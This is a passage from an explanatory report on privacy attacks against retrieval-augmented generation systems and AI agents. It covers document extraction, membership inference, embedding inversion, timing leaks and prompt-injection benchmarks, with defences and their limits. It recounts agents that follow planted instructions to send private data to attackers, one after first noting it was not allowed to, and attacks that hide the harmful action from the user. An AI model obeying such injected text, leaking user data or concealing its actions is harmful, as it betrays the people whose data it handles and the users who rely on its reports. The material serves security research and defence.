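None of the five attacks that He and colleagues compared with SECRET extracted any documents from the Claude system. In a separate test on GPT-4o mini, they removed parts of SECRET to see what each contributed. Without the adapted wording, the model refused every question. With that wording and randomly chosen subjects, the attack recovered 32.5%, and the full method for choosing subjects raised this to 54.2%.

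Later questions recover fewer new documents. On Gemini, the first 100 questions recovered nearly 30% of the store, and the next 200 added about 18 percentage points. If each question had returned ten documents at random, 100 questions would have recovered 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and 300 questions about 95%. A similarity search recovers less because it repeatedly returns documents that are close to many subjects, while others are rarely among the ten closest to anything the adversary thinks to ask. At the retailer, hundreds of general questions might miss a memo on an unusual subject, although someone who guessed the subject could retrieve it with one question.

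*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) tried to close this gap by estimating what topics a store covers. Its software collects keywords from the answers, groups similar ones and weights each group by size to form a rough map of the store's topics. A decay factor keeps the most common topics from dominating, and the software picks further topics that are far apart from each other.

They compared ALDEN with five earlier attacks, including the two early ones and the one from *Pirates of the RAG*. The others were RAG-Thief (Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which uses a language model to build new questions from text it has already extracted, and an attack by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) that aims each question away from what it has found. Each attack sent 250 questions to a system that returned three passages per question. On medical dialogues, looking for personal details, they recovered these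 numbers of distinct chunks:

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 103 | 153 |
| *Spill the Beans* | 208 | 375 |
| Cohen, Bitton and Nassi | 277 | 302 |
| RAG-Thief | 316 | 395 |
| *Pirates of the RAG* | 445 | 486 |
| ALDEN | 574 | 636 |

The totals with repeats exceed the 750 passages that 250 such questions can return, so these counts are more useful for ranking the attacks than for estimating what share of the store was copied. The medical dataset contains 200,000 dialogues, so even at one dialogue per chunk, 636 chunks would be about 0.3% of it. SECRET extracted slightly fewer documents, 481, but they made up 48.1% of a store with only 1,000 entries.

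Even a small share of a store can do harm if the adversary chooses it well. With ChatGPT-4, 91.9% of ALDEN's questions to the medical system leaked at least one personal detail, such as a phone number or an email address, compared with 13.0% for the *Pirates of the RAG* attack. Lyu and colleagues gave their software the true distribution of topics in each store, and it did only slightly better than with its own estimate. An organisation therefore gains little by keeping its store's topics secret.

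The attack takes little money or time. Writing 250 questions with a small commercial model cost about two cents, and each round on the medical store took about 26 seconds, so the whole run would take under two hours. At that pace, the competitor's 5,000 questions to the retailer would take a day and a half. A daily limit on questions per account would slow the copying, unless the competitor opened more accounts.

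### Copying the content without the wording

Attacks that ask for text word for word are fairly easy to recognise. Wang and colleagues tested whether an adversary could collect the data by asking only natural questions about the store's subject. The adversary knew only the general topic, such as health care, and used earlier answers to decide what to ask next. The answers were paraphrases, so checks for copied passages had little to detect.

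They report extracting more than 91% of text chunks with a 96% success rate, despite filters on both the questions and the answers. The 91% is presumably a share of the passages the searches returned, since it can hardly be a share of the whole store. Their medical store had 112,000 rows, and at four passages per question, extracting 91% of it would take more than 25,000 questions even if no passage came back twice.

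Wang and colleagues built a substitute RAG system from the extracted material, and it scored close to the original on multiple-choice and open questions. Substitutes built from the earlier attacks did much worse. For a company that sells access to specialist knowledge, a paraphrased copy that answers customers' questions equally well may be as damaging as a verbatim one. The researchers cite an estimate that building DBpedia, a public knowledge base, cost $5.1 million, which gives some idea of how much a copier could save.

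An adversary who receives paraphrases has to work out which sentences come from the store and which the model would have written anyway. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, put the same question to the RAG system and to an ordinary model with no access to the store. A sentence that resembles nothing in the ordinary model's answer probably came from the store. If *v* is the embedding of a sentence from the RAG system and *u*(1) to *u*(*m*) are those of the ordinary model's sentences, its score is

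*S* = max over *j* of cosine(*v*, *u*(*j*))

A low score suggests private material. Embeddings handle contradiction badly, since "this drug is safe" and "this drug is unsafe" lie close together, so a second model lowers the score if the closest pair of sentences contradict each other and raises it if the ordinary model's sentence implies the other. A small classifier makes the final decision.

The method found 91% to 96% of the private sentences in answers about medical dialogues and corporate emails, and 77% to 88% in answers from a store that mixed several fields. These percentages don't measure how much of the store was copied. They rest on little data, because Chen and colleagues asked 30 questions per store and tested the method on 30% of the labelled sentences. The 93.55% for one medical system, for example, would match 29 sentences out of 31. The researchers labelled the sentences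 by looking at the passages the system had retrieved. A real adversary can't see those passages, so they would have to train the classifier on their own RAG system and hope that it worked on the target.

### Six attacks under the same conditions

Papers on extraction use different databases, models and scores, and they usually report that the newest attack works best. Qi and colleagues ran six attacks on the same four datasets, which contain medical dialogues, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon entries. They call RAG-Thief by its newer name, CopyBreak. The scores below are distinct passages as a percentage of all passages retrieved, averaged over the four datasets. In the last column, the search drops any passage whose similarity to the question is below a threshold.

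| Attack | How it chooses what to ask about | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | Sentences a model writes at random | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | Strings of random word fragments | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Natural questions close to subjects that worked before | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| CopyBreak | New subjects, alternating with text that would adjoin passages it has found | 26.5% | 22.4% |
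| Random embeddings | Points typical of ordinary English text | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| Cohen, Bitton and Nassi | Points far from everything found so far | 60.9% | 24.0% |

With the threshold, Wang and colleagues' attack moves from fourth place to first, and the two attacks that explore best without it lose about half of their score or more. Those two build odd strings of fragments to hit a chosen point, and the strings aren't very similar to any real passage. Natural questions are closer to the passages, so more of their results pass the threshold. The score for Wang and colleagues' attack even rises, which is possible because the threshold also removes passages from the total. If the removed passages were mostly repeats, a larger share of the rest is new.

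The strong result for aiming at unexplored regions differs from that of He and colleagues, who found this approach worse than random text. The embedding model probably explains the difference. Qi and colleagues found that the attack works well when the adversary uses the same embedding model as the target and much worse otherwise, while attacks in natural language do about equally well either way. He and colleagues assumed that the adversary doesn't know the target's model. Keeping that model secret would therefore protect a company against attacks that aim at unexplored regions, but do almost nothing against attacks in natural language.

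All six attacks wasted questions because they did little to avoid asking similar ones. Even an attack that steers away from passages it has already extracted can ask nearly the same question twice. Every attack improved when Qi and colleagues also made each new question differ from the earlier ones. The random-embeddings attack rose from 56.9% to 71.8%, and Wang and colleagues' attack from 24.5% to 35.5%. Published results may therefore understate what a patient adversary could do.

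To copy a database, an attacker must get the system to repeat the retrieved text as well as retrieve it, and natural questions do poorly at getting it repeated. In tests with Chinese and Vietnamese medical data, answers to these questions overlapped with the source wording by about 2% or less, compared with 61% and 100% for the random-token attack, in which the attacker openly asks for the text.

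The format of the store also affects how much it leaks. Some RAG systems turn documents into a graph of short statements, each linking two things by a relation, such as "a customer returned an oak table". Qi and colleagues found that these stores leak more sensitive information per token than whole documents do, since the statements contain no filler. A retailer that converts its complaints into a graph to get better answers would therefore also make them more efficient to steal. Fixed-length chunks leaked the least, because cutting up the text breaks the narrative and overlapping chunks return duplicate text.

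### How the test systems differ from a company's

Many of these experiments used small models, such as Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and the larger ones are now old too. Newer models might leak more or less. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced retrieved text more faithfully than two small open models when an attack asked for it, because they follow instructions better. Lyu and colleagues also got more distinct chunks from larger versions of Llama 2. But better training can also teach a model to refuse, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in He and colleagues' tests when it was given a defensive instruction.

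The stores are mostly public datasets on a single subject. An adversary who knows that a store contains only medical dialogues has a good idea what to ask first, whereas a company's store may mix travel policies with contracts and old meeting notes. Chen and colleagues got lower scores on mixed material, which suggests that this variety makes copying slightly harder. Real stores also contain many drafts and near-copies of the same document, which could make an adversary waste more questions than a tidy dataset would.

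When an experiment uses public data, the model may also answer from its training data instead of the database. He et al. checked for this by running SECRET against the same kind of models without a document store, and recovered nothing. Their test counts only long passages reproduced almost word for word, which models seldom memorize. The problem is more likely to affect experiments that count single facts from well-known sources.

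A company can also require users to log in, limit how many questions they ask and look for accounts that move steadily through every subject in the store. The main experiments tested none of these measures, and Lyu and colleagues say they looked only at a standard pipeline without built-in defences. Agents may also change the results. An agent that rewrites a user's question before searching would give the adversary less control over which passages come back, but one that searches several times might fetch more passages. Qi and colleagues leave such systems for future work.

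### Defences that act on the text

The easiest defence is to tell the model not to reveal its sources, though a later request can override that instruction. This defence stopped most of the early attacks on commercial models, but SECRET adapts its wording to each target. He et al. tested four defensive instructions, and SECRET recovered 28.5% to 31.3% of the store within 100 questions under each. The model refused at most 1% of the questions.

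**Filters on the question** reject suspected attacks before the search begins. Qi and colleagues used a language model to decide whether each question was an attempt at extraction. It blocked most of the attacks that openly asked for the text but failed against natural questions, which contain nothing suspicious. DataSentinel, a detector for injected instructions tested by He and colleagues, caught SECRET's prompts for two of the four models but also flagged 96.1% of a collection of complex but harmless prompts. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of defences for RAG systems, describes a filter that blocked extraction prompts in English but still let 7.5% leak in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

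**A similarity threshold** had the strongest effect in the benchmark. At a cosine similarity of 0.3, it removed many of the results for artificial strings, and at 0.5 or 0.7 it brought the success of nearly every attack close to zero. But as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the system found far fewer of the passages that honest users needed. Tests by He and colleagues showed the same trade-off. A setting that excluded about half of the relevant documents still let SECRET recover 24.6% of the store within 100 questions. Liu and colleagues report that in early experiments by Zeng and colleagues, a threshold reduced copying but lowered the quality score of ordinary answers from 0.39 to 0.13.

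The retailer's customers often describe problems vaguely. A message like "my table is funny" may be no closer to the right manual page than an adversary's question, so a strict threshold would leave those customers without an answer.

**Rewriting** replaces the retrieved text with a summary. Qi and colleagues found that adding an instruction to summarise reduced verbatim overlap consistently. On the Vietnamese data, overlap for the random-token attack fell from 100% to about 4%. Lyu and colleagues summarised the passages before passing them to the model, but the number of leaked chunks hardly changed. The two teams measured different things. A summary changes the wording of a patient's record but may well keep the diagnosis and phone number, because those details make the summary useful.

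Lyu and colleagues tried three other changes. Rewording the adversary's questions and re-ranking the search results made little difference. Adding random noise to the embeddings reduced the leakage of personal details, but the amount of noise needed to reduce it meaningfully also spoiled the search results for other users.

**Output guards** compare the finished answer with the source passages and block or edit it if they match too closely. They must recognise copied text in whatever form the model writes it. When He et al. had the model disguise its output in a way that the adversary could easily reverse, two similarity checks detected none of the leaks. Developers can build a guard to undo the disguises they anticipate, but an adversary can look for others.

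### What defence papers test, and what an output guard leaves

Companies that choose a defence from the research literature may overestimate how well it works. Liu and colleagues analysed 118 papers, published up to July 2026, that tested ways to protect RAG systems. Of these, 108 reported an improvement. Only 21 mainly measured whether stored content was disclosed or reconstructed. The others focused on different measures, such as whether a watermark could prove that someone had used a dataset, or whether planted passages could corrupt an answer.

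The adversaries in these papers are mostly weak or unlike the retailer's competitor:

- Sixteen papers model an authorised user, who may query the service but not carry off its contents.
- Eleven let the adversary ask several questions and adapt to the answers.
- Fifty-one allow a single question, and another 25 allow no interactive questions at all.

The test data is often unsuitable as well. The most common test set, Natural Questions, appears in 35 papers and consists of general knowledge questions, while the Enron emails appear in 12. If a store contains few secrets, a low leakage rate may be due more to the store's contents than to the defence. The people who created the defences almost always ran the tests themselves. Only one of the 118 papers gave the reviewers little cause for concern about the independence of its evaluation.

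To see how much the choice of measure matters, Liu and colleagues built a test system with 192 documents, half from Wikipedia and half from scientific papers. People wrote three questions about hidden facts in each document, and the adversary never saw these questions. The adversary could ask three questions of its own, and the system returned three documents for each. An output guard undid simple formatting changes, then removed any run of eight words that matched a protected source. The adversary saw what the guard released or removed before asking the next question.

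On Qwen3-8B without the guard, the adversary copied a run of 20 words from 72.5% of the protected documents and recovered 60.0% of the hidden facts. The guard cut the copying to 0.0%, but the adversary still recovered 48.3% of the facts. That figure comes from 40 documents and has a 95% interval of 36.7% to 60.8%, so it is uncertain whether the guard reduced fact recovery much, if at all. Adding an instruction to summarise lowered fact recovery to 39.2%, and combining the guard with a permission filter lowered it to 22.5%.

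The guard is based on wording, so it can miss private facts. A sentence giving a customer's name and unpaid balance can be shorter than eight words, and the model can easily rephrase a longer one.

The results varied by model and source. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, the adversary recovered 31.7% of the facts despite the guard. With Qwen3-8B, it recovered 62.7% of the facts from Wikipedia and 24.4% of those from scientific papers, though the model may have known some of the Wikipedia facts from its training. People who read a separate sample of answers judged that the guard cut the share with substantial leaks from 66.7% to 38.9% on Phi-4-14B, and from 33.3% to zero on Qwen3-8B. Each of the percentages from this sample is based on 18 answers.

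The number of questions made the largest difference. With the guard in place on Qwen3-8B, the adversary had recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. Under the one-question limit used in 51 papers, the test would have ended with 3.3% recovered.

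## Experiments that recover hidden documents without the model quoting them

An output guard acts only on text that the model writes, but adversaries can learn about a hidden document without the model quoting it. Anyone with access to the chat window can check whether the service's answers fit the document. An adversary with a copy of the database's files can read the stored embeddings, and one with an account on a shared database can watch how it behaves when it hides rows.

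### Testing whether a document is in the store

Membership inference tests whether a particular document is in the organisation's RAG database. The adversary, who already has a copy of the document, asks questions that the service could answer well only by retrieving it, then compares the answers with the copy.

Early attacks asked directly whether a passage appeared in the model's context, and filters can easily recognise such questions. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used natural questions instead. Each question opens with a short summary of the document, to help the search find it, and then asks for something the system could answer correctly only by using that document. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack needs about 30 yes-or-no questions per document, plus a second model to supply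 reference answers.

Their own attack needs five open questions and no reference model. It splits each answer into separate claims and uses a language-inference model to check whether the adversary's document implies them. If the document implies many of the claims, it is probably in the store, while an answer of "I don't know" is evidence that it isn't.

Researchers usually measure such attacks by AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random document from the store higher than a random document from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. On three public collections of scientific and medical text, Nguyen and colleagues' attack reached up to 0.991, compared with 0.915 for the 30-question attack. With one model, Phi4-14B, the AUC stayed around 0.90 even when the system rewrote questions, re-ranked results or added noise to its answers. GPT-4, used as a detector, caught only about 6% of the attack's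 questions. A detector that flags questions unusually close to one stored document caught more, but also flagged up to 88% of harmless questions.

A high AUC can still leave an adversary with many wrong answers. Suppose someone tests 1,000 documents, of which ten are in the store, and the attack finds nine of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the others, that adds about 50 false alarms, and only about 15% of the flagged documents are in the store. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, there would be about five false alarms, and most of the flagged documents would be in the store. *E-MIA* (2026), which describes an attack built like an exam, therefore also measures how many stored documents it finds at false-alarm rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%. A near-copy of the document, or a fact the model learned in training, can also cause a false alarm.

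What a positive membership test reveals depends on the database. Suppose an employer has a copy of a letter referring an employee to an addiction clinic. If the clinic's assistant answers questions in a way that matches the letter, the employer learns that the clinic has a file on the employee, though nothing new about what the letter says. A positive result for a leaked draft contract could confirm that the draft is genuine. Membership tests also have a defensive use. Liu and colleagues list them among the ways a copyright owner can check whether someone has put their work in a RAG database.

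The attack works only if the system retrieves the document for the person asking. A permission filter that keeps the document out of the model's prompt should therefore stop the attack, but a filter that only removes copied wording from the answer may not.

### Rebuilding text from stolen embeddings

An adversary who copies a RAG database's files may get only embeddings, if the organisation encrypts the passages or stores them elsewhere. Morris and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that this offers little protection. Their method, Vec2Text, starts with a guess at the text and embeds it. A trained model, the corrector, compares the result with the stolen embedding and revises the guess, and the process repeats. If *φ* is the embedding model and *e* the stolen embedding, Vec2Text looks for a text *x* that makes

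similarity(*φ*(*x*), *e*)

as large as possible. This process is called embedding inversion.

The corrector has to suit both the embedding model and the kind of text. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a BLEU score of 83.0 out of 100 for reconstructions from unprotected embeddings, using a well-matched corrector on passages from a web-search dataset. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, so these reconstructions were close to the originals. The attack can fail almost completely when the corrector is a poor match. Newer methods try to remove this limit. Zero2Text and ZSinvert, both from 2025, need no training for the target's embedding model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, describes attacks that combine clues from several related embeddings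 or learn a field's specialist vocabulary.

#### Embeddings that survive deletion

Many vector databases use an HNSW index, a graph that links each embedding to its near neighbours so a search can move quickly towards the best matches. Removing an embedding would break these links, so the database often just marks it as deleted and leaves it out of the results.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 Wikipedia records into each of three systems, deleted 500 and read the index files directly. In ChromaDB, they recovered all 500 deleted embeddings almost unchanged. The FAISS index they tested has no delete function, so every embedding stayed in it too. They couldn't read Weaviate's file format, but the files grew after the deletion, which suggests Weaviate also keeps the data. An insider, a misconfigured cloud folder or an old backup could expose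 such files.

They then ran Vec2Text on deleted embeddings from several kinds of text. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them.

| Deleted text | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patient histories | 0.290 | Age and gender in every record |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.207 | Not counted |
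| Biographies of living people | 0.185 | 25.5% of names, 46.4% of places |
| Synthetic clinical records with abbreviations | 0.085 | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth |
| Real intensive-care notes | 0.009 | Not counted |
| Real intensive-care notes, with an adapted corrector | 0.232 | Not counted |

Vec2Text still scored about 0.073 on Wikipedia embeddings with so much added noise that almost nothing of the originals remained, because fluent generic sentences share some words with almost any text. That score is the baseline for judging the others. The attack scored barely higher on the synthetic clinical records, yet it recovered half of the surnames. Because the score averages over all the words, it can hide the exposure of the few that matter most.

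The tests on intensive-care notes show that a low score on an undefended system may only mean the attack was weak. The standard corrector had been trained on Wikipedia-style text and could recover almost nothing from doctors' shorthand. After the researchers trained it on medical text and improved its search for candidate wordings, the score rose from 0.009 to 0.232, although this covers only the records they retained from a set of 100 notes. The embeddings were equally exposed in both tests. Liu and colleagues argue that if a defence were tested on those notes with the standard corrector, the attack would score near zero even if the defence did nothing. A thief can also keep the embeddings until a better corrector exists.

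Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting a deleted embedding and destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, compared with 2.25 seconds to rebuild the index, and reduced recovery to zero. However, the encrypted entries stay in the graph, and searches returned only 90.4% of the results they should have. The keys also need separate, secure storage, because deleting a key from an ordinary database can leave it recoverable on the disk. The method can't protect copies made before the deletion, so an organisation still has to deal with its old backups. The researchers count the same limit against rebuilding the index.

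#### Encryption that still allows searching

Ordinary encryption would stop a database from comparing embeddings. Ye and colleagues designed a scheme for people who store documents with a cloud provider they don't trust. It multiplies each embedding *e* by a secret number *s* and adds a small random displacement *λ*:

*e*′ = *s* *e* + *λ*

The scheme encrypts questions similarly, but with less noise. It limits the noise so that a question clearly closer to one passage than another stays closer after encryption. The provider can then rank the encrypted passages, and the user decrypts the results on their own machine.

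Encrypting the embeddings cut the BLEU score of Vec2Text reconstructions from 83.0 to 12.4. Encrypting a batch of 128 took about 15 milliseconds, less than 19% of the time needed to compute the embeddings. Hiding the user's query by adding noise to it adds more overhead, because the user has to fetch extra candidates. In a store of 100,000 embeddings, the user had to fetch between 58 and 258 candidates to be sure of getting the best five, depending on the amount of noise.

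The fall in BLEU may overstate the protection. F1, which measures word overlap, fell less sharply, from 0.948 to 0.487, so the reconstructions still shared about half their words with the originals. Ye and colleagues also don't report testing an attack adapted to the encryption, such as a corrector trained on embeddings with the same kind of noise. The scheme doesn't stop the model from quoting a passage either, because the software decrypts the passage before the model reads it.

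### What a restricted user can learn about hidden rows

Many organisations keep everyone's records in one database and let each user see only some of them. To save time, a database may use post-filtering, which runs a query on all the records and then removes the forbidden results. Even when it removes all of them, the forbidden records can affect how long the query takes or how the permitted results score.

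In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) tested how much a restricted user could learn this way from PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database, and from two text-search systems, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch. The adversary had a legitimate account and could send many kinds of query, but couldn't read the files or get past the permission rules.

In PostgreSQL, the leak came from timing. If *Q* is the query and *P* the permission rule, the time is roughly

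time to run *Q* on all rows + time to check *P* on the rows that match

When no row matches, the second part is close to zero. When a hidden row matches, the user still gets an empty result but waits slightly longer. Earlier researchers had used this delay to test one guessed value at a time. Espiritu and Cash tested ranges instead, halving the range each time, so about 30 correct tests could identify one number among a billion.

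One experiment used a database of a million invented patients across 10,000 clinics, in which each doctor could see only their own clinic's patients. An attacker with a doctor's account recovered nearly every social security number in the table, then matched the numbers to postcodes and ages to rebuild rows.

The text-search systems leaked through relevance scores, which give more weight to rare words. Hidden documents count toward a word's rarity, so a user could add their own documents and compare scores to find out which words the hidden documents contained. Espiritu and Cash extended this to the beginnings of words, which let the user recover unknown words letter by letter, and then to sequences of up to four words.

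| Hidden data | What the restricted user recovered | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million social security numbers | 99.99% | 40.4 million | 2.5 hours |
| 100,000 patient rows, with the individual values already known | All rows | 14.3 million | About 1.3 hours |
| One email | Every indexed sequence of up to four words | 27,024 | About 12 seconds |
| 1,000 emails | Every indexed sequence of up to four words | 31.8 million | 6 hours |

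Joining the overlapping sequences gave long stretches of readable email, with some passages in the wrong order.

These results are a best case for the adversary because the patient table fitted in memory, the emails didn't change during the attack, and nobody limited the number of queries. A single timing test on a quiet server was almost always right when the permission rule looked up the doctor's clinic in another table, but with a simpler rule it was right 72.7% of the time. Repeating the test eight times raised that to 95.6%. Still, an adversary who wants one person's record needs far fewer queries than these results suggest.

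The experiments didn't involve an AI service or a vector search. Cosine similarity depends only on the question and the passage, so hidden documents shouldn't change a visible document's score in dense retrieval. They could change it in RAG systems that match words, if users can see the scores and add documents. An agent tool that only looks up an order number would give an adversary very little of the freedom that Espiritu and Cash assumed. A tool that runs any database query under the user's account would give much of it, although variation in the model's response time would probably obscure small timing differences.

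Closing the leak in PostgreSQL required both sorting each index by clinic first and rewriting the permission rule so that the database could use that order. The database then searched only the doctor's own clinic, and the timing test did no better than random guessing. The fix works only for rules that an index can express, and it slows queries for staff who are allowed to see every clinic. For text search, Espiritu and Cash suggest counting only words from documents the user is allowed to see, or leaving word rarity out of the scores for word completions. When they reported the leaks in January 2026, Elastic rated them low priority, and PostgreSQL and OpenSearch sent basic acknowledgements.

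Vector indexes can also leak information through their structure. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a server operator worked out some of the links between documents just by watching the paths searches took through an HNSW graph. A defence that hid these paths cut the share of links recovered from 18.3% to 6.8%, but it also made searches find fewer of the right documents.

### Separating users by secretly transforming embeddings

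Some researchers have tried to build permissions into the embeddings themselves. Each group of users gets a secret transformation, such as a rotation *R*, and a trusted server applies it to the group's passages and questions. Rotating two lists of numbers in the same way doesn't change their similarity:

(*Rq*) · (*Rp*) = *q* · *p*

A question therefore still matches passages from its own group. Passages from other groups have a different rotation, so their similarity to the question is usually close to zero.

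Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, tested three published schemes of this kind on medical questions and answers divided among nine groups. Every search returned at least one forbidden passage without protection, but none did under any of the three schemes. Ordinary search quality barely changed.

The schemes did much worse against an adversary who had some original embeddings together with their transformed versions. The adversary can use standard least-squares fitting to estimate the secret transformation from these pairs. A few hundred pairs are enough because embeddings vary mostly along a limited number of directions. The table shows how many pairs were needed to reproduce at least 80% of the correct top ten results, for embeddings with 384 to 1,024 dimensions.

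| Scheme | To recover the original embeddings | To forge a question for another group |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG, a secret transformation for each group | 300–400 | 500–1,800 |
| One shared rotation plus a marker for each group | 200–300 | 200–300 |
| Distance-comparison-preserving encryption | 300–400 | 500–1,200 |

In the scheme with a shared rotation, a user can learn it from their own group's pairs and then needs only one pair from the target group. An adversary who has the original embeddings can try to invert them into text. Ye and colleagues' encryption belongs to the same family as the third scheme, so it matters more that they didn't test it against an adapted attack.

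These attacks require a user to collude with the database provider to get the pairs, and a forged question must also bypass the trusted server. The provider can much more easily find out which passages belong to the same group by running a standard clustering method on the stored embeddings. The resulting clusters matched the true groups perfectly or almost perfectly in every test. At a law firm with one group per client, they could show how many documents each client's case involves, but not the client's name.

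Nouyep and colleagues suggest having a trusted server authenticate every question, changing the secret transformations regularly, or using stronger encryption where the embeddings must stay confidential, but they haven't tested these measures. Stronger encryption can be slow. In a comparison by Ye and colleagues, their own scheme encrypts 2,339 embeddings a second, while one based on homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, encrypts only 250 to 300.

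### Why permission checks on answers are not enough

In the invented example, user-scoped permissions limited a customer to 40 of the 1,000,000 documents. That limit applies only to requests that go through the service. Someone who copies the index files gets embeddings of all 1,000,000 documents, regardless of permissions. At the speed Chakraborttii and colleagues measured, one graphics processor could run a single round of Vec2Text on a million embeddings in about eight and a half hours. On Wikipedia text, a single round gave 98.4% of the quality of a longer attack.

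The retailer should therefore restrict access to the index files and their backups as tightly as access to the documents, and delete old backups on a schedule. Disk encryption helps if someone steals the disk, but not if an intruder reads the files through the running server. It doesn't stop timing leaks either. Espiritu and Cash repeated their PostgreSQL timing tests with encryption on and got essentially the same results.

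Separate indexes would prevent users of one index from learning about documents in another through shared scores or query times. But running many databases takes more work, which is why organisations share them. A separate index for each of the retailer's customers would be hard to justify, but one for payroll and personnel files would add little work.

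## Experiments that turn an agent's tools into a source of data

While a RAG search returns a few indexed passages, an agent's tools can query business systems directly. One call might return a customer's current address, an email that arrived a minute ago or every order from March. The agent can also use one result to make the next call. For example, it can find a name in an email, look up that person's customer number and use the number to retrieve years of orders.

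Some tools, such as the furniture retailer's email tool, can also send the data out. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. They add that a defence for one source of data often doesn't protect another. For example, access rules on a document store don't protect a password a builder has put in the agent's standing instructions.

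### How a benchmark tests for theft

A benchmark for this kind of theft gives the agent an ordinary task and plants an instruction in something the agent will read. At the retailer, the task might be to answer a complaint about a late sofa. The complaint contains an instruction to send another customer's address to a mailbox the adversary controls, and the theft succeeds if the address arrives there.

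Software checks the log of tool calls to see whether the agent leaked data. It also checks whether the customer got a correct reply, because an agent that refused every task would leak nothing but be useless. The worst result for the retailer is a run in which the agent leaks data and still replies correctly, because the employee sees a normal reply and has no reason to open the log.

Zhan and colleagues (2024) built one of the first such benchmarks, *InjecAgent*. In 544 of its 1,054 test cases, the agent has to fetch private data and then send it to the attacker. An agent based on GPT-4 followed the planted instructions in 24% of cases, and more forceful wording nearly doubled that rate.

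*AgentDojo*, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), made the tasks more realistic. Its agents use simulated email, messaging, travel and banking tools for tasks that can take several calls. It has 97 tasks and 629 security tests. In the first results, models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks when nobody attacked them, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding a separate model to detect injected instructions cut the attack success rate to 8%, but its false alarms stopped the agent from finishing legitimate tasks.

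Both benchmarks came with attacks written in advance, and newer models resist most of them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models, reports that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the common robustness tests. A low attack success rate on an old test is therefore weak evidence of safety. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work in which adaptive attacks easily beat defences previously reported to stop every attack.

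### Tests in which data is the only target

Most benchmarks mix data theft with other harms, such as deleting files or making payments. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents During Task Execution* (Alizadeh et al., 2025) covers only data theft. It adds attacks to AgentDojo that try to make the banking agent send out personal details it has seen while working. On average, about 20% of the attacks succeeded across 16 tasks, and about 15% across a larger set of 48.

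Most models withheld passwords even when the attack got them to give away other personal details. They were more likely to leak a password when the planted text asked for it along with one or two ordinary details. The attacks worked best when the user's own task also involved extracting data, because the theft then looked like part of that task. The retailer's agent looks up customer details all day, so it would probably be more vulnerable to these attacks.

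*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tests whether planted text works better when it imitates the model's own reasoning. The agent's only tool is a command line, and its task leads it to one of 100 Wikipedia pages, each containing a hidden instruction to find files of secrets in the workspace and upload them to an outside server. A second version of each page adds a paragraph of forged reasoning that justifies the upload.

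In one example, the user had warned the agent about malicious instructions, and the agent noted that it wasn't allowed to upload secrets. It then followed the forged reasoning and uploaded them. A warning in the retailer's standing instructions could fail in the same way, because the model would still have to distinguish its own reasoning from forged reasoning.

### A public competition against 13 models

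Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

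In each of the 41 scenarios, participants controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, a product review or a comment in a code file. They tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action, and in most scenarios they also had to keep its final answer from revealing that action. They could see how the agent responded, change the text and try again as often as they liked before submitting an attack for judging. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.82%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%).

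The participants had an easier job than the outsider who emails the retailer. They could read the whole conversation up to the planted text and knew exactly which tool call they needed, which a real outsider would have to discover first. But each attack got only one turn from the agent, so participants couldn't build up to a theft over several emails. Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit for a single turn and warn against reading them as rates for real deployments. The harmful actions went beyond theft. In one scenario, the agent marked an urgent email as read so that its user would miss a deadline.

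Successful attacks often worked on other models and in other scenarios. When the researchers ran 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, between 44% and 81% worked. A company that runs a cheaper model could therefore be compromised by an attack developed against a better one. Attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models seldom worked on the strongest. One template, written by a single participant, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

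### Figures for newer models

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, with theft of private data among the goals.

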